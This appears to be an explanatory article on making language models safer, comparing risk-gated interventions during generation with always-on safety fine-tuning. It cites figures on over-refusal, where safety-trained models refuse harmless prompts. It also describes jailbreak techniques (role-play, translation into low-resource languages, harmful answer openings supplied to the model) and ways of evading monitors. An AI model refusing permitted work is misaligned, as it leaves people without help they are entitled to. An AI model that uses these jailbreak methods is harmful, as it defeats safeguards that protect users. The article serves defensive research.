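# Gating safety interventions by predicted risk during text generation, compared with fine-tuning a model for safety everywhere

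## Two ways to make a language model's answers safer

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Developers train most public models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that usually refuses to explain how to commit a crime will sometimes comply. Developers can reduce these failures by changing the model itself, usually through further training. This requires no system for detecting risk, but it affects harmless answers as well as harmful ones. Alternatively, they can leave the model unchanged, estimate during each answer whether the text is becoming unsafe, and intervene only when the estimated risk is high. This can leave harmless answers unaffected, provided the estimates are accurate and come early enough for the intervention to work.

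### How a model writes an answer

A language model generates an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model takes the prefix, meaning the prompt and the answer so far, and gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the prefix is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again, until the model produces a special token that ends the answer.

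Between the prefix and the probabilities lies a stack of layers. Each layer computes a hidden state for every token position: a list of numbers, typically between a thousand and ten thousand of them according to Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*. A hidden state depends on the token at its own position and on earlier tokens, never on later ones. From the final layer's hidden state at the last position, $h$, the model computes a score $z_i$ for each token $i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

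$$z = W h + b, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

Training sets $W$ and $b$, and the model's operator chooses the temperature $\tau$, which controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. If the four words above were the whole vocabulary, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the probability of "all" from 0.44 to about 0.58 and reduce that of "that" from 0.08 to about 0.02. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

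Two features of this procedure matter for safety. Everything that shapes the next-token probabilities passes through that last hidden state, so it is a natural place to look for signs of an unsafe answer. The software also draws tokens at random, so one prompt can lead to many answers.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and adapters

A refusal is an answer that declines the request. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a typical training example, in which a user asks how to obtain someone's social security number and the answer declines because doing so without consent is illegal and unethical. The model generates "I'm sorry" the same way it generates any other words, with no separate mechanism for refusing, because training has made those tokens probable after that kind of prompt.

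A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past safety training. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define the attacker's aim as finding the prompt that maximises the probability of a response that a judge would class as harmful. Because the aim is defined by probability, an attack can be worth making even if it fails on most attempts. Attackers present a request as role-play, translate it into a language such as Zulu where safety training is weaker, or split it into innocent-looking questions spread over several turns.

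Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which adjusts its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. For safety, the examples typically show refusals of harmful requests or pair a better answer with a worse one. Developers can adjust all the weights, or they can freeze them and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. In the common LoRA design, a frozen weight matrix $W_l$ in layer $l$ becomes

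$$W_l + g\,\frac{\alpha}{r} B_l A_l$$

where $B_l$ and $A_l$ are two thin matrices, $r$ is their shared inner dimension (the rank), $\alpha$ is a scaling constant and $g$ is a switch set to 0 or 1. The saving is large. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 for that matrix holds 65,536. Setting $g$ to 0 gives back the original matrix exactly.

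An adapter can therefore serve either approach. A developer can leave it on permanently, as a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, or keep it off until a monitor detects a risk. *Activated LoRA* (2025) describes adapters designed to be switched on partway through a text and to reuse the results that the original model has already stored for earlier tokens.

### One formula for both approaches

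The original model, before the safety change under discussion, is the base model. (Textbooks often keep that term for a model with no instruction or safety training at all. Here the base model has usually had some of both.) Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRI*, built a gated system for models that take images as well as text, and their rule for the next token covers both approaches:

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) & \text{if } g_t = 0 \\ p_{\text{mod}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) & \text{if } g_t = 1 \end{cases}$$

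Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $y_t$ is the next token. The gate $g_t$ compares a risk score with a threshold. When the gate is closed ($g_t = 0$), the software draws the next token from the base model's distribution. When the gate is open ($g_t = 1$), the software draws from a modified distribution. In SafeRI, this distribution comes from the same model with a safety adapter switched on. An always-on change is the special case where $g_t = 1$ for every token of every answer.

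Until the gate first opens, every token is drawn from the base model's distribution, so with the same random draws the base model alone would have written the same text. If the gate never opens, the whole answer is the base model's answer, including any mistakes. This holds by construction, whatever the adapter would have done. It stops holding once the gate has opened, even if the gate later closes, because the base model is then continuing a text that contains tokens it might never have produced.

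A gated system guarantees that the base model's answer stays the same whenever the risk score remains below the threshold, even if that answer is dangerous. It can therefore improve only the answers its monitor flags. An always-on change doesn't depend on a monitor to detect danger, but because it applies to every answer, it doesn't guarantee that answers that were already fine will stay the same.

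Some methods that work at the time of use are always on, so they are not gated. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights alone and places a separate defender in front of it. The defender blocks some requests and attaches a written risk report to all the rest, so the model never receives a request as the user wrote it. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of always-on methods that adjust the next-token probabilities. At every step of every answer, they multiply each token's probability by a factor that grows with its estimated safety. Gated methods differ from all of these because they sometimes generate text from the untouched base distribution.

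### Two requests, two systems

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate safety training with a harmful request, "How can I embezzle money?", and two possible replies. One calls embezzling a felony and declines, and the other begins by recommending fake expense reports. As an example of a harmless request, an accountant might ask how auditors detect embezzlement.

In the always-on system, changed weights compute every token of both answers. For the harmful request, the change should make the model more likely to begin with a refusal and less likely to begin with the recipe. The accountant's answer may match what the base model would have written, or differ in wording or detail. It may also become a refusal if training has linked the word "embezzlement" too closely to declining.

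In the gated system, the base model starts both answers. It will often refuse the harmful request unaided, and the risk score should then stay low. In another sample, the answer starts to describe fake expense reports. The score rises above the threshold, the adapter switches on (one token later in SafeRI), and the text turns towards a safe ending. Ma and colleagues trained their adapter to make this turn with a short phrase such as "I should stop here". The words written before the turn remain unless the system can also remove them.

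The accountant should get the base model's answer unchanged. But a good answer on detecting embezzlement will probably mention fake expense reports, and that phrase may trigger a crude monitor. Einbinder and colleagues call an intervention unnecessary when the answer would have been safe without it. A gated system can degrade the content of a safe answer only through these false alarms, so how much the gate harms ordinary users depends on how often they occur and how much damage each one does.

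### Why the prompt does not settle the risk

A simpler design would judge the request once, before the model writes anything. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested how far the request determines the outcome. Four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts twenty times, using five random seeds (the numbers that fix the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label across their twenty runs. One request for harmful instructions received three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones.

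These figures need careful interpretation because a change from refusal to a heavily hedged partial answer counts as a flip, and the twenty runs mix temperatures that a real service would not mix. Even at temperature zero, where the answers should be identical, between 5% and 12% of prompts flipped, which Larsen attributes to small numerical differences between runs and to inconsistent labelling. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% flipped. Instability also varied by topic. Larsen classed 89% of copyright-related prompts as unstable, but none of the fifteen about self-harm. The request settled the outcome for most prompts but not for a sizeable minority, and an extra safeguard can make the most difference in those borderline cases.

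Einbinder and colleagues define a quantity that makes the limitation precise: the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the base model continues from the prompt and the tokens so far. Before the first token, this probability is an average over every answer the model might give. Larsen's request, with eight full answers in twenty, would have a risk of about 0.4 if only full compliance counted as unsafe. That number describes the request well but not any single answer, since each answer is either safe or unsafe. As the tokens accumulate, the estimated probability can move towards 0 or 1, but a gate that has only the prompt must treat all twenty answers alike.

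### Where a gate can sit

Wang and colleagues sort guardrails, their term for defences that monitor a model without altering it, by the stage at which they act. A gate on the prompt acts before generation starts and sets one value of $g$ for the whole answer. It can stop a request before the model uses any computation on an answer, but it cannot take into account which answer the random draws will produce.

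A gate that runs after the answer is generated can judge the complete text. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a prompt that a guard model passed as safe but correctly flagged once the response was included. However, *HE-Guardrail* (2026) points out that this delays the verdict, because the model must finish generating first. The usual remedy is then to replace the whole response with a stock refusal, which discards any useful part.

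A gate that runs during the answer comes between them and can change its setting at every token. It has more evidence than a gate on the prompt and can act before the harmful part is complete, but it must judge unfinished text, and a dangerous sentence may begin with the same words as a harmless one. Surveys label this stage "intra-processing", but the term also covers methods that inspect the model's internal signals while it processes the prompt and do not monitor the answer.

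A developer can use more than one gate, and any gate works in addition to the base model's own safety training. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it gets past both the guardrail and the model.

### Global in the weights, global in behaviour

Critics of safety fine-tuning often call it a global change. Ma and colleagues centre their case for gating on this criticism, arguing that an always-on adapter also modifies benign answers, as well as refusals that the base model would have given anyway. The altered weights do take part in computing every token, but the model's behaviour may not change everywhere, since those weights can still give nearly the same probabilities as before on most prompts and very different ones on a few.

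Some training methods aim for that. For harmless prompts, *ThinkSafe* (2026) trains on the base model's own answers, keeping only those that pass a safety filter. The difference between this training target and the base model's distribution can be measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt, the divergence is $-\log \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the base model's answers that the filter accepts. If the filter accepts 99% of the answers to a harmless prompt, the divergence is about 0.01, which is close to no change. This result describes the target, and imperfect training can still make the model differ from it.

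*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) provides experimental evidence that a permanent change need not do broad damage to a model's abilities. An always-on adapter trained on refusals made models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while their scores in mathematics, science and coding stayed close to the original, although individual answers may have changed. By contrast, Ma and colleagues' own adapter lowered a 9-billion-parameter model's average on general tests from 67.85 to 60.44 when left on throughout. However, they had trained it to correct answers that were already becoming unsafe, so its effect from the first token onward may not be a good guide to fine-tuning designed to be always on.

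A gate with a very low threshold opens on nearly every answer, so the system behaves much like one that always intervenes, but it also has to run a monitor. The choice between the two approaches depends mainly on how much fine-tuning changes harmless answers in practice and how often a gate opens on them, both of which have to be measured.

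## Fine-tuning a model for safety in every answer

Safety fine-tuning starts with a set of harmful and harmless prompts, paired with the answers developers want. Training adjusts the model's weights until it tends to give such answers, and developers then check whether it has also started refusing harmless requests. The choice of examples strongly affects both how well the protection holds and how much less helpful the model becomes for ordinary users.

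### From examples to changed weights

In supervised fine-tuning, training raises the probability of each wanted answer token by token. For a harmful prompt $x$ and a safe answer $r$ of $n$ tokens, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(r_i \mid x, r_{<i})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The loss is small when the model gives every token of the safe answer a high probability. It contains no example of an answer to avoid.

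Preference optimisation uses pairs, a better answer $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$ to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a widely used version known as DPO. For one pair, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

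Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a copy of the model frozen before this stage, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first logarithm measures how much training has raised the probability of the better answer compared with the frozen copy. The second measures the same for the worse answer, and the loss falls as the gap between them grows. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. When $\beta$ is large, a small gap is enough to make the loss low, so training soon changes the model very little.

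At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made a refusal 148 times as likely as before and a harmful recipe 148 times less likely, the expression in brackets is about 1 and the loss is 0.31. Further updates from this pair then have roughly half their initial weight, because the model already ranks the two answers correctly.

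The formula replaces an older two-stage procedure. Developers first trained a separate reward model on human comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to maximise its score minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the frozen copy. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $r(x,y)$ is now the reward. Solving for the reward gives the logarithms in the DPO loss plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the loss compares two answers to the same prompt, so training needs no separate reward model.

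Neither loss directly controls what happens on prompts outside the training set, so developers mix in ordinary conversations. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) used 12,260 ordinary pairs and 1,367 safety pairs. When they tried equal shares, the model became much less helpful without becoming meaningfully safer. They also discarded about 90% of their source safety data because many prompts had nothing to do with safety and some of the supposedly better answers were unsafe.

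The last step is a test for over-refusal. XSTest, a common choice, contains 250 harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python program. Developers need this test because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on a test made up only of harmful prompts.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Training on refusals teaches a model to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a small change in wording can move a request from one group to the other. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe two prompts that asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same electrical calculations for igniting a pyrotechnic charge at a distance. The model fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

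OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, trains the model to give as much help as its safety policy allows. In the supervised stage, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, grading models score each answer for safety $s$ and helpfulness $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

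$$r = h \cdot s$$

For example, a detailed answer that is fully helpful but breaks the policy somewhat, with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.4$, earns a reward of 0.4. A general overview with $h = 0.7$ and $s = 1$ earns 0.7, and a bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ earns only 0.1. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safer alternative, so the model can earn a good reward even when it has to decline a request.

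OpenAI compared two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini, intended to differ only in their safety training. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. The new training made answers safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same elsewhere, except on openly malicious requests about illicit acts, where answers were slightly less safe. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 and safety advice 2.

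Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to another 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The main benefit was greater helpfulness at similar safety, though the new model's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of training research that has also moved from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

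### Protection that fades after the opening words

A model can refuse reliably and still have little protection once a harmful answer has begun. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow alignment: training has changed the model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product,

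$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

and training can make it tiny by lowering only the first factor. If the first token appears anyway, the rest of the answer can be as likely as it was before training.

Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, began its answers to 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they placed a refusal phrase at the start of answers from the version without safety training, harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Much of the apparent safety therefore came from the opening words alone. When they gave the safety-trained model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content in 42.1% of cases. An attacker can supply such an opening where the software allows it, and random sampling can also produce one.

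The usual training data make this outcome likely. People don't naturally write answers that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, and a model that has learned to refuse from the first word rarely generates them during reinforcement learning. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the effect to the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights. An answer that opens with a refusal normally continues as one, which the original model already predicts well. Later tokens therefore contribute little to the gradient, and the update mainly changes the opening.

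The strongest measurements come from particular open models, so they don't show that safety alignment is equally shallow in every current model. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) likewise treat explanations in which safety training changes outputs without fully changing internal representations as hypotheses specific to the models tested. A monitor that keeps checking during the answer can help most where alignment is shallow, because the model's own protection is weakest there.

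### Training a model to turn back

Developers can also train the model on answers that have already gone wrong. Qi and colleagues built what they call safety recovery examples: a harmful prompt $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and then a refusal $r$. Their loss combines these with ordinary prompts $x'$ and the answers $y'$ that the model gave before this training:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\leq k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

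Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives a normal refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The training used only 256 harmful examples and an $\alpha$ of 0.2, which put most of the weight on keeping ordinary answers the same. It greatly reduced harmful continuations, while the model's win rate against a reference model on general instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

A recovery example teaches only one turn per answer. Youliang Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, add a second term that teaches the turn at every position:

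$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log p_\theta(\text{“sorry”} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

For a harmful answer of 200 tokens, the sum contains 200 points where the next word should be "sorry". The harmful tokens appear only as context, so training doesn't make them more likely.

On a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, this method, called decoupled refusal training, cut the average success rate of six attacks from 70.6% to 8.8%. One attack hides a harmful request inside a programming task, so the danger becomes clear only as the model completes the code. This attack succeeded 88% of the time after training with only the recovery examples, compared with 86% after ordinary safety training. Training with only the term for every position reduced the figure to 28%. The model trained with both refused before giving any harmful steps in almost all cases.

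The extra protection came with a rise in over-refusal on XSTest from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data lowered over-refusal to 18.0% but raised attack success from 8.8% to 13.2%. The remaining test prompts came from the same collection, so 18.0% may understate over-refusal on unfamiliar requests. Even so, the large drop suggests that a lack of borderline examples in the training data caused much of the over-refusal.

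Changing the training schedule can also strengthen protection later in an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely each token of a harmful answer becomes after training. For tokens 20 to 100, its staged curriculum raised the average reduction in log-probability from 3.3 to 9.0. A typical token in that range became about 8,000 times less likely than in the unaligned model, up from about 27 times.

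### A stop signal inside the weights

A model that has started a harmful answer can refuse to continue, but the earlier words remain in the answer. Zhang and colleagues added a reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the software shows the user only the text that follows it. The earlier text stays in the prefix, where it can help the model write a safer second attempt.

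Training starts with supervised examples in which an unsafe beginning is followed by the reset token and then a safe answer. This stage alone had little effect, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reset on only 0.2% of safety prompts. DPO then taught it when to reset. Some training pairs ranked an unsafe beginning followed by a reset and a safe answer above the complete unsafe answer. Others ranked an uninterrupted safe answer above a response in which the model reset partway through a safe answer and then gave an unsafe one. After DPO, the model reset on 49.9% of safety prompts, and 1.5% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 5.2% after ordinary DPO on the same data.

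Zhang and colleagues infer from the high reset rate that the model sometimes discarded safe beginnings. On safety prompts, users waited about a second longer on average for the first visible token, but resets almost never occurred in tests unrelated to safety. Operators can make resets rarer by subtracting a constant from the reset token's score at each step, which works much like a gate's threshold. Subtracting 5 removed most of the delay and kept safety similar, while subtracting 20 doubled the rate of unsafe answers.

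Discarding a whole answer is wasteful when one offensive comment appears after pages of good code. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the model to specify how many tokens to delete. The first training examples are good answers with harmful passages inserted. Reinforcement learning follows, with another language model as the critic. An answer receives a reward of +1 if it is safe throughout or if the model repairs it successfully. The penalty is 0.5 for an unnecessary deletion, 0.2 for a failed repair and 1 for an uncorrected violation.

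In tests on harmful queries from real conversations, attack success fell from 24–28% to 1–2% across five models, and scores on four ability tests barely changed. When Sel and colleagues blocked the deletion tokens in one trained model, its attack success rate rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% before training. Most of the improvement therefore depended on correcting answers, although a model trained to rely on deletion may do worse without it than one that never learned to delete. The critic is needed only during training. Training each model took about 800 GPU hours.

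Methods that train a model to emit a reset token make fine-tuning more like gating. The model scores the reset token, like any other token, by applying one learned row of $W$ to the final hidden state. Ma and colleagues' risk monitor for SafeRI is also a linear function of the final hidden state. In both systems, whether to intervene depends on the current prefix. But training for resets also changes the weights that produce the hidden state and every ordinary token, so even an answer with no reset may differ from the base model's.

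*ShallowDefend* (2026) places the decision earlier, before the reply. Its model writes an explicit assessment, then a decision that controls the reply. The trained model's probabilities differ from the unaligned model's throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and gradually converge afterwards. The decision acts like a gate at the start of the answer, except that the same weights produce both the assessment and the reply.

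### The case for changing the weights

Fine-tuning needs no separate detector that might miss a danger, and it can make a harmful answer unlikely from the first token. But the model can still fail to recognise a disguised request, and then nothing else in the system will catch it.

Ordinary fine-tuning also adds no computation at run time, since the changed weights replace the old ones and each token takes the same amount of computation as before. The reset methods are a partial exception because generating the text they discard takes extra computation.

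Fine-tuning also puts the protection in the model's weights, so anyone who downloads a published model gets it. A separate monitor works only if they choose to run it, so when a company releases a model it will not operate, training is the only safeguard that users receive by default. However, later fine-tuning can weaken that protection, and methods that delete text also need software to carry out the deletion.

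Fine-tuning can also change the whole answer. OpenAI's safe-completion training can lead a model to plan, from the first sentence, a useful overview that leaves out dangerous details. When a gate triggers an intervention halfway through an answer, the model has usually written the earlier text without such a plan.

### Why harmless answers change too

The same weights produce answers to harmful and harmless prompts, so an update meant for one prompt can affect another. Suppose one step of supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a refusal $r$ to a harmful prompt $x$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the effect on some answer $y'$ to a different prompt $x'$ is approximately

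$$\Delta \log p_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid x)$$

The product on the right is positive when the two answers depend on the weights in similar ways. This puts the accountant's question about embezzlement at risk, because it shares vocabulary with the harmful one and refusals of both would share wording. Ordinary examples in the training mix can counteract this, but only for prompts similar to them.

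In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested this sharing by copying weights from safety-trained models into otherwise identical models without that training. They focused on the feed-forward weights, which process each token position separately within a layer. In one pair of models, copying these weights restored 19 of 30 refusals of harmful prompts but also transferred 11 of 30 mistaken refusals. Copying only the attention weights, which combine information across positions, restored five correct refusals and no mistaken ones.

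The 11 in 30 result shows that the weights that produce the useful refusals also produce many of the mistaken ones. It does not estimate everyday over-refusal, because all 30 harmless prompts were ones that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. In the other pair of models, copying the feed-forward weights transferred no mistaken refusals, but only five prompts were available for that test. Copying some smaller selections of layers worked better than copying all the feed-forward weights, which suggests that wanted and unwanted refusals are partly separable.

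Training can limit side effects on general prompts. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports a method that strongly changes token probabilities throughout answers to safety prompts while keeping the average change on general prompts very small. The model can still start refusing a few harmless prompts when the average change is small, so measuring that average doesn't replace a direct test for over-refusal.

### A recipe that reduced over-refusal

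Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to state the purpose of a request before answering it. Their harmful examples were 100 disguised requests, each paired with the plain request behind it. A larger model used both versions to explain the hidden purpose and then write a safe answer. For the two open models they tested, they added five harmless examples for every harmful one, each also with a statement of purpose.

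The purpose was deliberately not labelled as safe or harmful, because a wrong label could trigger a needless refusal. When asked "How can I smash my exam next week", the trained model inferred that the user wanted to do well, while other defences sometimes refused or treated the question as being about cheating.

An attack that repeatedly rewrites a harmful request succeeded 88% of the time on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters before this training, and 19% after. On GPT-4.1-mini, its success rate fell from 98% to 40%. Both models also refused fewer harmless XSTest prompts than before. Plain fine-tuning on harmful requests and safe answers substantially increased over-refusal and left the Llama model no safer against the same attack, which succeeded 98% of the time. Since the first kind of training reduced over-refusal, changing a model's weights does not necessarily increase it.

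The attack success rates omit less severe failures, because a judge model scored harmfulness from 1 to 10 and only a 10 counted as a success. Yeo and colleagues identified refusals by searching for standard phrases, which can miss unusual wording. The method also needs extra tokens in every answer to state the purpose, which offsets some of the computation that fine-tuning saves when the model runs. Fewer refusals did not guarantee that a model kept its abilities. The Llama model lost 4.8 percentage points on a science test, while a Qwen model of similar size lost nothing.

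## Predicting from a partial answer whether it will turn unsafe

A gate that acts during generation needs a risk score for unfinished text. Developers usually get one by training a monitor, either a separate language model or a small classifier attached to the base model, on partial answers labelled by risk. Partial answers are hard to label because the same opening can lead to a harmful or harmless answer. Much of the difference between monitors comes from how their developers handle this problem.

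### Already unsafe, or likely to become so

In boundary detection, the monitor estimates whether the prefix already contains unsafe content. Developers mark the first token at which a training answer becomes unsafe, then label all earlier prefixes safe and all later ones unsafe. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a monitor from the Qwen team, works roughly this way. In forecasting, the monitor instead estimates how likely the finished answer is to be unsafe.

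*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between a boundary detector and a forecaster with an answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". The detector may score this as safe because it contains no instructions yet, but the forecaster should score it as risky if most continuations would supply them.

Once an answer contains a clear violation, both methods should give a high score. A forecaster can warn before then, which is useful because the gate can change only the tokens still to come. However, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster causes some unnecessary interventions. If the gate intervenes at a risk of 0.7, three in ten answers at exactly that risk would have ended safely without intervention.

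### Future risk as an average over continuations

Kavumba and colleagues define the risk of a prefix as the expected harmfulness of the finished answer:

$$V(x, y_{\leq t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y} \sim q(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\leq t})}\big[J(x, y_{\leq t}, \tilde{y})\big]$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is a continuation of the answer so far, $y_{\leq t}$, drawn from a model $q$. The judge $J$, usually another language model, scores the completed answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). Einbinder and colleagues use the probability of a safe ending, which equals $1 - V$ if the judge gives only 0 or 1 and $q$ is the base model.

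Developers can't check every possible continuation, so they sample some and average the judge's scores. Suppose they sample 16 continuations from one prefix and the judge labels 4 unsafe. The training target for that prefix is then 0.25, whether or not the original answer was harmful.

A target based on 16 sampled continuations is imprecise. If the true risk is 0.25, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / 16}$, or about 0.11. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, measured the error by comparing smaller samples with samples of 128. With 16 continuations, the typical error was 0.07, and 3.6% of prefixes switched between safe and unsafe. Using 32 reduced that share only to 2.8%, so they settled on 16.

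The definition also limits how early any monitor can warn. When the same model continues the text, the risk before a token equals the average risk after it, weighted by the probability of each possible token. Suppose the next word will be "However" with probability 0.2, and the risk is 0.85 after "However" and averages 0.10 after other words. The current risk is then $0.2 \times 0.85 + 0.8 \times 0.10 = 0.25$. A monitor that triggered an intervention before this word would also interrupt the four in five answers that were about to become safer.

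Real answers can turn unsafe abruptly. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, describe one that calls poaching illegal and damaging, then uses "However" to introduce a step-by-step guide.

*FreoStream* (2026) instead forecasts by prompting a language model to summarise the most likely content to come, asking for high-probability outcomes rather than rare ones. If a prefix has a 0.25 risk of turning unsafe, the most likely outcome is safe, so the summary could miss a danger that sampling would reveal.

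### Marking the unsafe tokens

Boundary labels are the most direct kind. For SafeRI, Ma and colleagues mark one position in each unsafe training answer, just before the first clearly risky token. Only the hidden state at that position is labeled positive. Sampled states from the prompt and the early part of the answer are labeled negative, and the rest are left out of training. The monitor therefore learns to predict whether the next token is likely to make the answer unsafe.

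These labels need careful annotation, and the right position is often debatable. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that danger can emerge gradually and that a boundary can shift with how the software splits text into tokens. Marking the boundary too early causes unnecessary interventions, while marking it too late lets unsafe text through, particularly since the adapter acts one token after the warning.

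They tested the monitor on pairs of partial answers to the same XSTest prompt. One answer in each pair refused or redirected the request, and the other showed willingness to comply. At a threshold of 0.8, the monitor flagged 92.0% of the unsafe answers (recall), and 88.5% of the answers it flagged were unsafe (precision). Since both answers in a pair had the same prompt, the monitor must have used the answer itself to distinguish them. But the safe answers were all refusals or redirections, so the test doesn't measure false alarms on helpful answers with alarming vocabulary, such as the accountant's answer about detecting embezzlement.

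Li and colleagues wanted to label every token without paying human annotators. They built a dataset of 29,000 prompts and answers and had a language model classify each sentence as harmful or benign. A simple rule then labelled content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful if they appeared in a harmful sentence, and all other words as benign. They had also tried asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, but manual checks showed poor results. The rule mislabels harmless content words in harmful sentences, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it misses some dependence on context.

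They used these labels to train the Streaming Content Monitor, or SCM. Its loss combines errors on individual tokens, errors on the whole answer and a penalty for contradictions between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}} = -\log(1 - c + c\,m)$$

where $c$ is the predicted probability that the whole answer is harmful and $m$ is the highest score of any token. If $c$ is 0.9 but no token scores above 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. If one token scores 0.9, it falls to 0.09. The penalty thus pushes what the monitor learns from complete answers into its token scores. When the system is running, it stops an answer once the number of harmful tokens reaches a chosen limit.

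The experiments show why a monitor needs training on partial text. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge complete answers, then applied it to answers as they grew. It wrongly flagged 37% of benign answers, compared with 2% for an SCM of the same size. The SCMs reached a verdict after 18% of the tokens of a harmful answer on average. However, the test answers came from the same dataset as the training answers. Some of the harmful answers were also written by a model without safety training, and these may be more blatant than the occasional failures of a safety-trained model.

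### One label for a whole exchange

Judging a complete exchange is much easier than labeling each token. The difficulty is using that single verdict to train a monitor that must score every position.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain what goes wrong if every position simply inherits the final label. Suppose two exchanges share a harmless opening, but only one later becomes harmful. The opening then appears once with the label 1 and once with the label 0. For a score $s$, the average cross-entropy loss is

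$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log s - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-s)$$

which is lowest at $s = 0.5$. Training therefore teaches the monitor to give a harmless opening a score of 0.5.

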